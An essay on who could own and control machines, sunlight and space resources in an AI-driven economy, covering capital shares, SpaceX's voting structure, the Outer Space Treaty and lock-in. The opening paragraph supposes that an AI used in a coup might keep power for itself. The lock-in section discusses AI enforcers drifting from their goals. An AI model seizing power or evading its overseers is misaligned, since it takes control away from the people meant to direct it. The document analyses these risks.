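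A commenter on an online version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and planning, and could hardly use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had aims of its own, it might keep the power for itself. A careful plotter would therefore wait until alignment was reliable. That makes coups less attractive in the early years, but progress on alignment would remove one reason not to attempt them. Reckless plotters might not wait, but even they would need capable robots, because today's armies rely on people to fly, guard, repair and supply almost everything.

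### Could one company do it alone?

Davidson thinks a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, but considers it unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. The first company to automate AI research might get one by improving its software very quickly, then buying most of the world's AI chips before anyone caught up. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors.

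The company would then have to turn its lead in AI into factories and robots. Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at $400 trillion, far too much to buy. He supposes that the company gets $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. If the capital doubled every month, the company would have

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

and would own more than everyone else combined. If the capital doubled once a year, which is his estimate for the first automated factories, the company would have only $1.7 trillion when its monopoly ended.

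The target may be lower than $400 trillion, because a robot economy doesn't need all the buildings that people use. By Binder's figures, private plant and equipment in the United States is worth about one year of American output. If the same were true worldwide, the company would have to match about $100 trillion and double its capital every six weeks. That is still about nine times as fast as Davidson's estimate. He later added that the company would have more capable AI by the time the nine months began, which makes very fast doubling more plausible than he had first thought.

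A company has one advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help a competitor catch up. But it would still need ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, and those firms could wait a few months and deal with someone else unless it gave them a large share of the profits. It would also need its government to let it build an industrial base that it could use to make weapons, and governments have broken up companies that posed much smaller threats.

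A partnership between the company and the government may be more likely. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign competition give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies absorb much of the energy and transport industries, and national security concerns then draw them into the state. The companies could punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho doubts that this would lead to explosive growth, and thinks output could shrink as people lost their incomes and stopped learning skills. Such a partnership could therefore control most of the world economy without making it much larger.

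## Who would own the machines and receive the income

Somebody would own the machines, whichever country or company came out ahead. Economists divide income into a labour share, which people earn by working, and a capital share, which owners receive as profit, interest and rent. The International Labour Organization puts labour's share at a little over half of world income. Most people depend on income from work because they own little. The poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of the world's wealth, according to the World Inequality Lab. If machines could do every job, wages could shrink to almost nothing while the machines' owners became richer than ever.

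### Why more machines might stop raising wages

So far, more machines have generally made workers more valuable. A firm that buys more lorries has to find more drivers, and a driver can move far more than a porter with a handcart. Whether this continues depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use σ% more machines per worker. When the number of machines per worker rises by a factor of m,

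capital income / labour income = starting ratio × m^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose labour and capital each get half of all income today, and machines per worker rise 500-fold, the same increase in energy use needed to reach Sagan's Type I.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labour's share of income afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4% |
| Unlimited (machines replace people perfectly) | 0.2% |

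In the top row, labour gets nearly all the income, but the total hardly grows, because most of the new machines have nobody to run them. Most estimates for existing economies put σ below 1. Robots that could do any job would move the economy to the bottom row.

The machines would also limit wages. If Binder's $30,000 robot body worked day and night for five years, it would cost about 70 cents an hour, plus electricity, computing and repairs. Few employers would pay a person much more than that total for the same work, unless customers cared who did it. Machine-made goods would become cheaper too, but land and energy might not.

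### Piketty's argument with robots

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to collect in fewer hands, because fortunes usually grow faster than the economy. Most economists thought he was wrong about the past, because diminishing returns to capital limit how far the largest fortunes can pull ahead.

In late 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty may still be right that inequality will grow. They said that the need for workers to run extra machines limits the returns to capital, and that robots would remove this limit. Wars and careless heirs have also broken up fortunes, but AI could make the world more stable and help owners control what their descendants do with the money. Poor countries would lose out too, since cheap labour is much of what they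 can offer investors. The essay's main remedy is a steep tax on capital.

Differences in saving would then matter enormously, as they did for the two groups of investors in the earlier example. Suppose that wealth doubles every year if its owners reinvest the whole return. A group that reinvests 90% doubles its wealth nine times in ten years, while everyone else reinvests 50% and doubles theirs five times. If the first group starts with 10 out of a total of 100, after ten years they have

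10 × 2^9 = 5,120 and 90 × 2^5 = 2,880

The first group now owns 64% of all wealth, although nobody has taken anything from the others, who are 32 times as rich as before. At an ordinary return of 5% a year, the first group would need about 140 years to reach that share, and in that time several generations of heirs could spend the wealth, divide it or give it away.

Richer owners could save more without being especially thrifty. In this example, capital pays about 70% a year to owners who spend the return as it arrives. Someone with $50,000 who spent $35,000 a year would have nothing left to reinvest, while someone with $500,000 and the same spending would reinvest 90% of the return. But $50,000 would be enough to live on indefinitely, so a fairly small amount of capital could protect people from the loss of their wages, if they acquired it in time and the high returns lasted.

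They would also need access to the same investments. Trammell and Patel worry about this because much of the growth in AI companies happens before the public can buy shares. SpaceX's history supports them. In May 2025, SpaceX valued its shares at $37 when it granted options to senior staff. Thirteen months later it expected to sell shares to the public at $135. By early November 2026 they were trading at about $123, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Tumbles 9% as Democratic Sweep Clouds Tesla Merger*. Private investors and employees had more than tripled their money, while people who bought at $135 had lost about 9%. The first five months of trading in one company are weak evidence, and the shares may still do very well.

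### Work that people want other people to do

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, replied to Trammell and Patel that people will keep wanting things from other people, and so create work for one another, however good the machines get. Many customers would still prefer a human nurse, priest or musician. On this view, labour keeps some value because customers are paying partly for a human to do the work.

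Owners' spending on human services could make workers rich even if labour's share of income became tiny. Suppose output grows 500-fold, owners consume half of it, and a tenth of their consumption goes on human services. Labour would get only 5% of income, but that is 25 times today's total output, or about 50 times what workers earn now. If owners reinvested 90% instead, workers would still earn about ten times as much as today. However, the jobs would depend on owners' tastes, and the owners who saved most would end up with most of the wealth while hiring the fewest people.

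Some of those wages might also go to landlords. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of Capital In The* (2018) quotes Piketty on the economist David Ricardo, whose chief concern in 1817 was how land prices and rents would change over the long term. Ricardo expected a growing population to bid up the price of land until landowners took an ever larger share of income. He was wrong about Britain, which imported grain and moved into industry. In an automated economy, factories could make more machines but not more building sites, ore deposits or orbits, so Ricardo's argument might apply better than it did in his time.

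For now, computing hardware is the scarce input. Anthropic makes some of the world's best AI models, but it has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, or about four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

### SpaceX's shares and votes

Owning a share of the income doesn't necessarily bring a share of the decisions. SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 12 June 2026. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed beforehand with the US securities regulator, offered the public Class A shares, which have one vote each. Elon Musk owns most of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. Both classes receive the same dividends. The percentages of the company below are calculated from the filing's share counts.

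| Musk's holding | Before the offering | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company, without award shares he hasn't earned | 42% | 40% |
| Share of the company, with those shares | 48% | 46% |
| Share of the votes | 85.1% | 84.4% |

The filing's cover gives Musk 82.4% of the votes after the offering, because it leaves out 350 million shares that he has an option to buy and seems to use an earlier share count. The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put him at 79% in April. On any of these counts, other investors own more than half of the company but have at most about a fifth of the votes.

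Shareholders' votes affect income too, because the board they elect decides whether to pay dividends and how to spend the money the company raises. Fortune (2026) reported that more than three-quarters of the $80 billion SpaceX hoped to raise was already committed, mainly to repaying debts and buying radio spectrum. One of the lenders was Valor Equity Partners, whose founder sits on SpaceX's board.

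Musk could keep control with a much smaller stake. Class B shareholders choose 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five out of eight. Class B shares normally convert to Class A when sold, so the remaining Class B holders keep that power. SpaceX has also given Musk about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he can vote but hasn't yet earned. By the filing's counts, he could sell every share he has earned and still choose most of the board by voting the unearned ones. Those shares depend on his staying employed, but only a majority of Class B votes can remove him as chief executive. He can also pass Class B shares to relatives and trusts with their extra votes intact, so his heirs might inherit control.

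Musk may soon control much more, because SpaceX and Tesla, his electric car and robot company, are considering a merger, though they have agreed no terms. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger* reports Barclays' estimate that he would own about 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes. He now has about 20% of the votes at Tesla, and has said he fears being ousted after helping to build "this enormous robot army". The merged company would make rockets, satellites, AI and humanoid robots, with plans to make chips. No other company would put as many parts of a self-copying industry under one person's control.

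### Mars and 100 terawatts

Musk earns the award shares only if SpaceX meets targets for both its market value and its projects in space. For the first billion shares, its market value must pass a series of milestones from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, and it must establish a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million people. For the other 302 million, its market value must pass milestones from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, and it must complete data centres away from Earth "capable of delivering 100 terawatts of compute per year".

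The second target is hard to interpret. A watt is already a rate, one joule per second, so "terawatts per year" can't describe a steady level of power use. It could describe the capacity SpaceX adds each year. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) supports this reading, since the company hopes that a base on the Moon will allow "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth". The drafters may instead have meant 100 terawatts running at once, or confused terawatts with terawatt-hours, a unit of energy.

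| Reading | Power | K on its own | Satellites needed at 250 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terawatts running at once | 10^14 W | 0.80 | 400 million |
| 100 terawatts added every year | 10^14 W after one year, 10^15 W after ten | 0.80, then 0.90 | 400 million a year |
| 100 terawatt-hours a year | 1.1×10^10 W | 0.41 | 46,000 |

On the first reading, one company's data centres would use five times as much power as all of humanity does now. The third reading would require fewer than 50,000 of the million satellites in SpaceX's request to the FCC. That reading is the least likely, but a board whose members Musk had mostly chosen would certify whether he had met the target, and could therefore also decide what the target meant.

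The targets have little effect on who is in charge, because Musk can already vote the award shares and would still have about 81% of the votes without them. The targets do give him a strong financial reason to expand. According to IBTimes UK, the research firm Equilar estimates that the shares would be worth $719 billion if SpaceX reached its highest market value target.

### What shareholders, courts and regulators could still do

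Shareholders who dislike all this have few options besides selling, which can lower the share price and make it more expensive for SpaceX to raise money. Under SpaceX's bylaws, a shareholder who wants to put a proposal to a meeting must hold at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the voting shares for six months, then seek support from holders of 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than a fifth of the votes, so the proposer would have to seek Musk's support.

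Shareholders need 3% of SpaceX's shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law lets companies set this threshold. By contrast, an investor with nine Tesla shares challenged Musk's 2018 pay award in Delaware. A judge there cancelled the award in January 2024, but the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025. SpaceX shareholders also give up jury trials and, unless the company agrees, class actions. To win a case against a director over how they ran the company, shareholders generally have to prove fraud, deliberate misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.

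Courts can still punish Musk personally, but two securities cases against him have not taken away his voting rights. In 2018, after the securities regulator accused him of misleading investors, he paid a $20 million penalty and gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years. In March 2026 a jury found that two of his statements about buying Twitter had broken securities law, a verdict he is contesting.

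Regulators have more power over the company itself. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) warns that delays to launch or radio licences could seriously disrupt its business. As a customer, the US government also accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business, according to Semafor. But SpaceX is the government's main launch provider, so grounding its rockets would also keep many government satellites from launching.

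Politics could also affect the merger. SpaceX's shares fell more than 9% in a day after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and IBTimes Australia reported that investors feared trouble for the deal. Independent directors at both companies are examining the merger. One independent SpaceX director, Donald Harrison of Google, resigned the day after the election (Arroyo, 2026, *SpaceX director Donald Harrison resigns from board a day after US election*). SpaceX said he had no disagreement with the company. Independent directors can slow a deal or demand better terms, but Musk chooses most of the board's members.

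### Other AI companies and state ownership

SpaceX is an extreme case, but other leading AI developers also separate voting control from financial ownership. The founders' figures in the table are approximate and date from 2025.

| Company | Who can choose most of the board | Their financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of votes | About 13% |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, with just over half of votes | About 12% |
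| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | About 26% when the company restructured in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | A trust set up to protect its public mission | None for the trustees |

OpenAI and Anthropic use the separation to stop investors from having the final say. At Anthropic, though, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The arrangement could come under more pressure once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, and Fortune reported that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026.

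Control by a nonprofit board can fail, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its staff. If AI systems did the staff's work and took orders from the board, it could dismiss a chief executive much more easily. If they took orders from the chief executive, the board would have even less power than in 2023.

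A government could own the machines instead. Norway's government owns 67% of the oil company Equinor but leaves business decisions to its managers. The Saudi government owns most of the oil company Aramco. In both countries the public nominally owns the state's share, but only Norwegians can vote out the ministers who act for them. State ownership of the machines, like state ownership of oil, would spread the income widely only if the people in charge were accountable to the public.

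Governments can also own part of a company without controlling it. The United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but it has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Intel is now working with SpaceX and Tesla on Terafab, the chip factory those two companies are planning. Taxpayers may therefore receive some of the income from Musk's expansion while having almost no say in it.

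### Would owners keep what they own?

All these arrangements depend on the machines doing what their legal owners want. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Trammell and Patel's essay for assuming that people will keep control of AI and that property rights will hold.

Property can last for centuries. The Grosvenor family acquired a large piece of what is now central London through a marriage in 1677 and still owns much of it, even though Britain has since industrialised, fought two world wars and given the vote to millions of people who owned no land. Owners have rarely been the strongest people in society. A frail pensioner keeps her house because the police would remove an intruder, and the police don't take it themselves because their own homes and salaries depend on the same laws. An aligned AI police force would have no use for the house. People who owned 97% of the world's wealth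 might also prefer to leave small owners alone, since taking the last 3% would add little to what they had and would make their allies fear losing their own property.

Legal title has also failed to protect owners from people with enough force, including the governments that are supposed to uphold it. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed about 800 of England's monasteries and confiscated land they had owned for centuries, under laws passed by Parliament. In 1918 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russia's large industries without compensation. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003, and the state then used tax claims to break up his oil company, Yukos.

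Property rights seem most likely to survive when many people share both ownership and control of force. They are most at risk when control of force passes to new people, as it would if machines replaced human police and soldiers. Whoever commanded the machines could ignore or rewrite the share register. Large owners would have reason to seek that command themselves, because someone else could otherwise use it against them.

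Fast growth would make it easier for today's owners to keep their property until civilisation reaches Type I. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a government or a usurper cancels their property rights. If energy use grew by 2% a year, reaching Type I would take 310 years, and the rights would have only a 4% chance of lasting that long. If energy use doubled every year, it would take nine years, and the chance would be 91%. The annual risk would probably be much higher than 1% during such rapid growth, because so much wealth would be at stake. If the risk were 20% a year, the rights would have only a 13% chance of lasting nine years.

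Who owns the machines and receives their income may depend on whom the machines obey when their owner, their manager and a court disagree. A Texas court can order SpaceX to hand over a factory in Texas and send officers to take it. To seize a factory on the Moon, the court would need machines that followed its orders even when the company told them not to.

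## Who could claim sunlight, orbits and minerals in space, and for how long

Under present law, no country owns or can claim the ground under a factory on the Moon. But the builder owns the factory itself, just as on Earth, and no rule limits how long that ownership lasts. A company could therefore gain control of a great deal of energy without owning any territory, by filling the right places with its own machines.

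### What the Outer Space Treaty covers

More than 110 countries, including every major space power, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I makes space free for all of them to use. Article II prohibits "national appropriation", so a country cannot make any part of space its own by claiming sovereignty over it, by using or occupying it, or by any other means.

UNOOSA, the United Nations' space office, summarises Article VI as making governments responsible for national activities in space, even when private firms carry them out. Governments must authorise those activities and keep supervising them. Most space lawyers conclude that a company can't take territory its government couldn't take, although a minority read the word "national" literally and think Article II doesn't apply to private owners.

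Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a space object keeps legal authority over it, and going into space doesn't change who owns it. The article also covers objects built on another celestial body, so it would apply to a lunar factory made by other lunar factories. If SpaceX registered such a factory in the United States, American law would still apply there, but a court would have no means to enforce its order.

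The treaty is also easy to leave. Under Article XVI, a country can withdraw by giving a year's notice, during which an industry that doubled every year would double once.

### Who can own minerals

The treaty doesn't mention mining. A later treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, calls the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and commits its members to setting up an international system to manage mining when it is about to become feasible. The agreement also covers the rest of the solar system. But fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

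The United States' Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens own, use and sell any resources they extract in space, but disclaims American sovereignty over the places those resources come from. The usual comparison is with fishing, where a crew owns its catch but not the sea. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws.

Comparing space mining to fishing in waters nobody owns works well for small amounts. But if a fleet took every fish, there would be none left for anyone else, even though the fleet didn't own the water. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would turn Mercury into solar collectors, and a company that carried it out while claiming only what it had extracted would at some point own the planet.

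The Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement that the United States launched with seven other countries in 2020, support the American position. Some 60 countries have signed, though not China or Russia. The signatories affirm that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation. They also plan to announce "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with them before coming close.

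### Where the UN talks stand

A United Nations working group is trying to agree on principles for space resources. Its work plan, set out in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, runs from 2022 to 2027 and ends with a text that the General Assembly might adopt. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* records that the group met in April 2026 and scheduled up to six more meetings to reach consensus by 2027. The group published a consolidated draft in September. The principles are non-binding and governments can still revise them, according to Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026).

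In an earlier draft, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, Freeland and Ahmed (2025) put disputed wording in square brackets and moved the most contentious clauses to a separate part. Those clauses included the American position that extraction isn't inherently appropriation and one that would have allowed temporary safety zones. There was still no common understanding on the extraction clause that October, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

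Two other clauses would be hard to reconcile with taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm. Under one, also in the contentious part, governments should avoid "the destruction of a celestial body in which space resources are located". Under the other, from the less disputed part, miners should restore a site to its original condition afterwards, as far as practicable.

Neither would regulate sunlight. The draft's definition of space resources covers minerals, water and gases, and a bracketed phrase excludes "satellite orbits, radio spectrum, solar energy". That exclusion makes sense in a text about mining, and no government is planning to capture the Sun's whole output. But sunlight is the resource that separates Type I from Type II on the Kardashev scale, so even if these talks succeed completely, the largest resource could still have no specific rules.

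### Orbits and radio frequencies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is the only international body that allocates anything like a place in space. Governments file plans for satellite systems with it, and generally whoever files first gets priority, so later systems must avoid interfering with earlier ones. To discourage hoarding, the ITU requires an operator to have a satellite working within seven years of filing. Operators of large constellations must then have a tenth of their satellites working within another two years, half within five and all within seven. The FCC's deadlines for SpaceX's million satellites follow the same steps.

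Filing plans for satellites costs little compared with building them. In 2021 Rwanda filed plans for more than 300,000, about twenty times as many as are working today. The deadlines for filling orbits limit such claims, but they would not stop a company that could build enough satellites to meet them.

The ITU is extending its work to the Moon. In November 2026 its member states passed their first resolution on lunar exploration, and ten countries have now filed plans for radio systems on or around the Moon, according to IT-Online's *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (2026). But the ITU protects radio links, not access to sunlight. Its rules cover only frequencies up to 3,000 gigahertz, far below those of the laser links SpaceX plans to use. A swarm that communicated by laser and used its power where it was collected would have little need for the ITU.

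### A company that fills the best orbits around the Sun

Suppose a company puts billions of solar collectors into orbit around the Sun at Mercury's distance, where light is almost seven times as strong as at Earth. It claims no territory and tells other companies they are welcome to use any gap they can find.

The company's home government would have to authorise the project under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, and other governments could complain to it. They would probably start with Article II, arguing that the company has appropriated the orbits "by means of use or occupation". The company would answer that each collector passes through any point for only an instant, and that nobody accuses today's satellite operators of appropriation when they use an orbit for decades. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them. Other governments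 rejected the claim, but that established only that countries can't own an orbit by declaration. No court has decided how crowded an orbit must become before its use counts as appropriation.

Article I's guarantee of free access doesn't cover an empty orbit, because it applies to "all areas of celestial bodies" and an orbit isn't part of one. Article I also requires space as a whole to stay open to use "on a basis of equality", but the company would say it respects this, since the law lets anyone else launch collectors too.

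Under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, a government that expects its project to interfere harmfully with others must consult them first, but it doesn't need their consent. Countries are liable for damage their space objects cause, but the Liability Convention defines damage as injury to people or harm to property. A rival whose collectors received less light would lose income but suffer neither kind of damage. If the swarm darkened the Earth, the case for damages would be much stronger, though money might not repair the harm.

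These complaints would be even weaker while the swarm was small. A swarm that captured 1% of the Sun's output would have about 200 billion times the power humanity uses today, but it would block only about 1% of the light reaching everyone further out. Until then, the company could truthfully say that it had left nearly all the sunlight for others. If the swarm doubled every year, it would capture the other 99% less than seven years later. That would leave little time to agree on binding rules, given that the UN working group will have taken five years to draft non-binding principles.

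Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski described a smaller version of this problem in 2016. A few peaks near the Moon's south pole, with a combined area of about one square kilometre, get almost constant sunlight. A country that put a sensitive solar telescope on one of them could ask everyone else to stay away to avoid disturbing it, and so in effect take the peak without claiming it.

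The gap in the law also leaves the company exposed to a competitor, who could build a second swarm closer to the Sun and block the first swarm's light. At a tenth of the Earth's distance, the second swarm would need only about a fifteenth as much collector area as the first to capture all the light. Heat might prevent this, because a black plate there would reach about 770°C, far too hot for ordinary solar cells. No law forbids it, though, and the company has no legal right to the light it depends on. To secure its supply, it would have to be able to keep others out of the space between its collectors and the Sun.

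### Would a small lead capture nearly everything?

Davidson calls this kind of expansion "grabbing new resources" in his paper for Forethought. Unclaimed resources on Earth, such as the high seas, could also help a country get ahead, but Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A country that used a temporary lead to take the solar system's resources would have more than 99.9% of all resources, even if it took nothing on Earth.

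Davidson doesn't assume that this would happen. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others saw that losing the race would leave them at its mercy. The expansion then wouldn't increase the leader's dominance, but it could still make it last. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once it has invented everything worth inventing, the others would normally catch up and its share would fall. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system by then, the others won't have the resources to catch up.

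He leaves open whether a leader could turn 60% into nearly 100%. A simple calculation shows what that depends on. A swarm that starts from one square kilometre of collectors needs about 55 doublings to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance. If the leader is n doublings ahead of its only rival when the space runs out, its share is

2^n / (2^n + 1)

| The leader's advantage | Doublings ahead (n) | Leader's share when the space is full |
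|---|---|---|
| It starts with 60% of the collectors | 0.6 | 60% |
| Its rival takes 2% longer over each doubling | 1.1 | 68% |
| It starts two doublings earlier | 2 | 80% |
| Its rival takes 10% longer over each doubling | 5 | 97% |
| It starts ten doublings earlier | 10 | 99.9% |

A larger starting fleet therefore matters much less than a faster copying process. A rival that was 10% slower would lose little ground over a few doublings, but after 55 it would have only 3% of the total. The calculation assumes that the rival never improves. If it adopted the leader's design halfway through, it would end up with about 15%.

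Launch capacity matters mainly at the beginning. SpaceX launches more than four-fifths of the mass that reaches orbit, and if every collector had to come from Earth, it might launch a similar share of them. But Metzger's cheapest plan for a lunar industry needs only 12 tonnes of equipment, which several countries could send. After that, a country with few rockets could keep up with the leading country if its machines copied themselves as quickly, unless the leader refused to sell it chips or blocked its launches.

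Safety zones could also give an operator that starts early a large share of the Moon. If every lunar factory had a zone with a radius of 2 kilometres, three million factories would cover the Moon. A single operator that started with one factory and doubled the number every year could reach that total in 22 years. Under the Artemis Accords, the zones are supposed to be temporary and to respect free access, so they don't create property. But a zone lasts as long as the operation inside it needs protection, so a zone around a self-copying factory would have no obvious end date.

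### Attack and defence in space

Whether followers could keep a small share, or break up a large one, depends on whether it's easier to attack or defend in space. Today's satellites are easy targets because they are fragile and follow predictable paths. In August 2026 the European Union warned about anti-satellite missiles, jamming, cyberattacks and spacecraft that approach others without explanation, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. So far 38 countries have promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles.

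According to Defense Daily, Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Countries may still put conventional weapons in orbit. Around the Sun, even a stone could serve as a weapon. At Mercury's distance, two objects orbiting in opposite directions would meet at about 96 kilometres a second, so a one-kilogram stone would hit with the energy of roughly a tonne of TNT.

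A large swarm would nevertheless be hard to destroy. Each stone might break one collector out of billions, and the factories could replace it. An attacker firing a laser from as far away as the Earth is from the Sun would see the target where it was eight minutes earlier, and the beam would take another eight minutes to arrive. By then, a target accelerating at a thousandth of the Earth's gravity could be 5 kilometres from its expected position. Surprise attacks would also be difficult because the heat from engines and factories shows up clearly against cold space.

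A new swarm has none of these protections. Destroying one factory and its first square kilometre of collectors might end a country's effort. Attack would therefore probably have the advantage in the first few years, and defence later. This is bad for stability, because a leader would have a reason to stop competitors before they became established, and competitors would have the same reason to strike the leader first. Earth-based nuclear weapons could deter both sides while people and industry were still on Earth.

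Planets would be much more vulnerable than swarms. The Earth can't move out of the way or spread out, and whoever controlled a few per cent of the Sun's output could overheat it. A country could keep its territory, army and seat at the UN and still depend on the restraint of whoever ran the collectors.

These arguments are based on physics, and nobody has fought a war with such weapons. A way to disable a swarm's software, for example, could make attack easier at every stage.

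### How a division could become permanent

Unequal divisions of land and power have rarely lasted, however secure they looked. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and the Aztec empire after about a century. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of the causes of such collapses. A sufficiently powerful institution could then pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

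The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written constitutions are poor at this because nobody can ask the drafters what they would think of a new situation. People could question an AI system, or a digital copy of a human mind if such copies became possible. If two countries agreed to split the Sun's energy equally and someone later invented a way to extract matter from the Sun, a preserved system that understood the agreement could judge whether the split also covered that matter.

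The institution's records would also have to survive. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong in any year, and machines compare all the copies once a year and correct the minority. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong in a given year would be about three in a million. With five, it would be one in a hundred million. With eleven, it would be less than one in a quadrillion, so the chance of losing the digit over a billion years would be less than one in a million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that no single accident could destroy them all.

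Finally, it would need loyal enforcers. Coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers and officials change sides. Aligned AI systems wouldn't change sides or grow old. Ageing may matter less than expected, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule for only four more years without ageing. Most of the added stability would have to come from preventing defeat and rebellion.

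They think a dominant institution would need to watch everyone else only closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competing power, or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. People have often moved away when others already owned the good land, and the ban on settlement would remove that option.

A division of sunlight might be easier to lock in than a religion or an ideology, because enforcers could tell from each party's waste heat how many watts it captured. But the argument assumes that one institution dominates, or that most of the world's powers agree to create one. If two hostile powers each held half the sunlight, they would have no common enforcer, and the division would last only while neither could gain by attacking.

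Claims could become permanent even if no one chose permanence at the start. Governments might first want a few decades of stability to survive a period of very fast change, then extend the arrangement once the expensive parts were in place. Some of what they preserved could be good, such as a law reserving a share of sunlight for future generations. That law would need the same protection as a monopoly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as democratic votes.

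### Drift, rebellion and distance

Perfect records wouldn't guarantee constant behaviour. An AI system that runs an industry has to keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with its other knowledge, as they seem to be in people, learning could change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up unaltered copies of the original system to decide important questions, and having many copies with different experiences vote. In the extreme case, the institution could ban the kinds of thinking that might change its goals, including much of philosophy. They consider this part of their argument the least certain.

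It also depends on solving alignment first. Error correction preserves mistakes too, so an institution that slightly misinterpreted its founders' intentions would keep doing so for as long as it lasted.

Human rebels would have little chance against an army of machines that never changed sides. But if every machine were a copy of the same system, an attack that worked on one could work on all of them, and a majority vote among them would not help. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that some machines would drift from their original goals.

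Distance is a mild problem for enforcement within the solar system, where signals take hours at most, but a serious one beyond it. The nearest other star is 4.2 light years away. If a colony there stopped obeying and doubled its industry every year, that industry would be about 18 times as large by the time anyone at home found out, and more than 300 times as large before a reply could arrive. An institution could send enforcers with every expedition, but it would have to trust them to stay loyal without supervision.

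That wouldn't necessarily return control to people. If many independent groups left in different directions, nobody could bring them back under common rules, which Finnveden and colleagues also count as a form of lock-in. Neither the original owners nor a future government that wanted a fairer division could control them.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but he counts lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". His caution is reasonable for claims about billions of years, which nobody can test, but an arrangement wouldn't have to last nearly that long to matter to the people under it. A swarm that doubled every year could be complete within the lifetime of someone who saw its first collectors launched. If its owners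 kept out competitors until then, they would leave almost no unclaimed sunlight for anyone else.

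## Proposals to share the output and keep decisions in human hands

An equal share of the Sun's output for everyone alive today would be

3.8×10^26 watts / 8.3 billion people ≈ 4.6×10^16 watts each

One person would then have more than four times the power of a whole Type I civilisation, and about 2,400 times what all of humanity uses now. Nobody could use that much for food, housing and travel. Some people infer that the owners of a high-energy civilisation would share willingly, because they would lose almost nothing by it.

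How small a fraction of their energy the owners would give up by sharing it depends on when they do so. Suppose they want to give everyone in the world a very comfortable life, and that this takes 100 kilowatts per person, roughly ten times what the average American uses.

| Civilisation's power | Share needed to give everyone 100 kW |
|---|---|
| Today's | 44 times the total |
| Type I | 8% |
| Sagan's Type II | 8 parts in a trillion |
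| The Sun's full output | 2 parts in a trillion |

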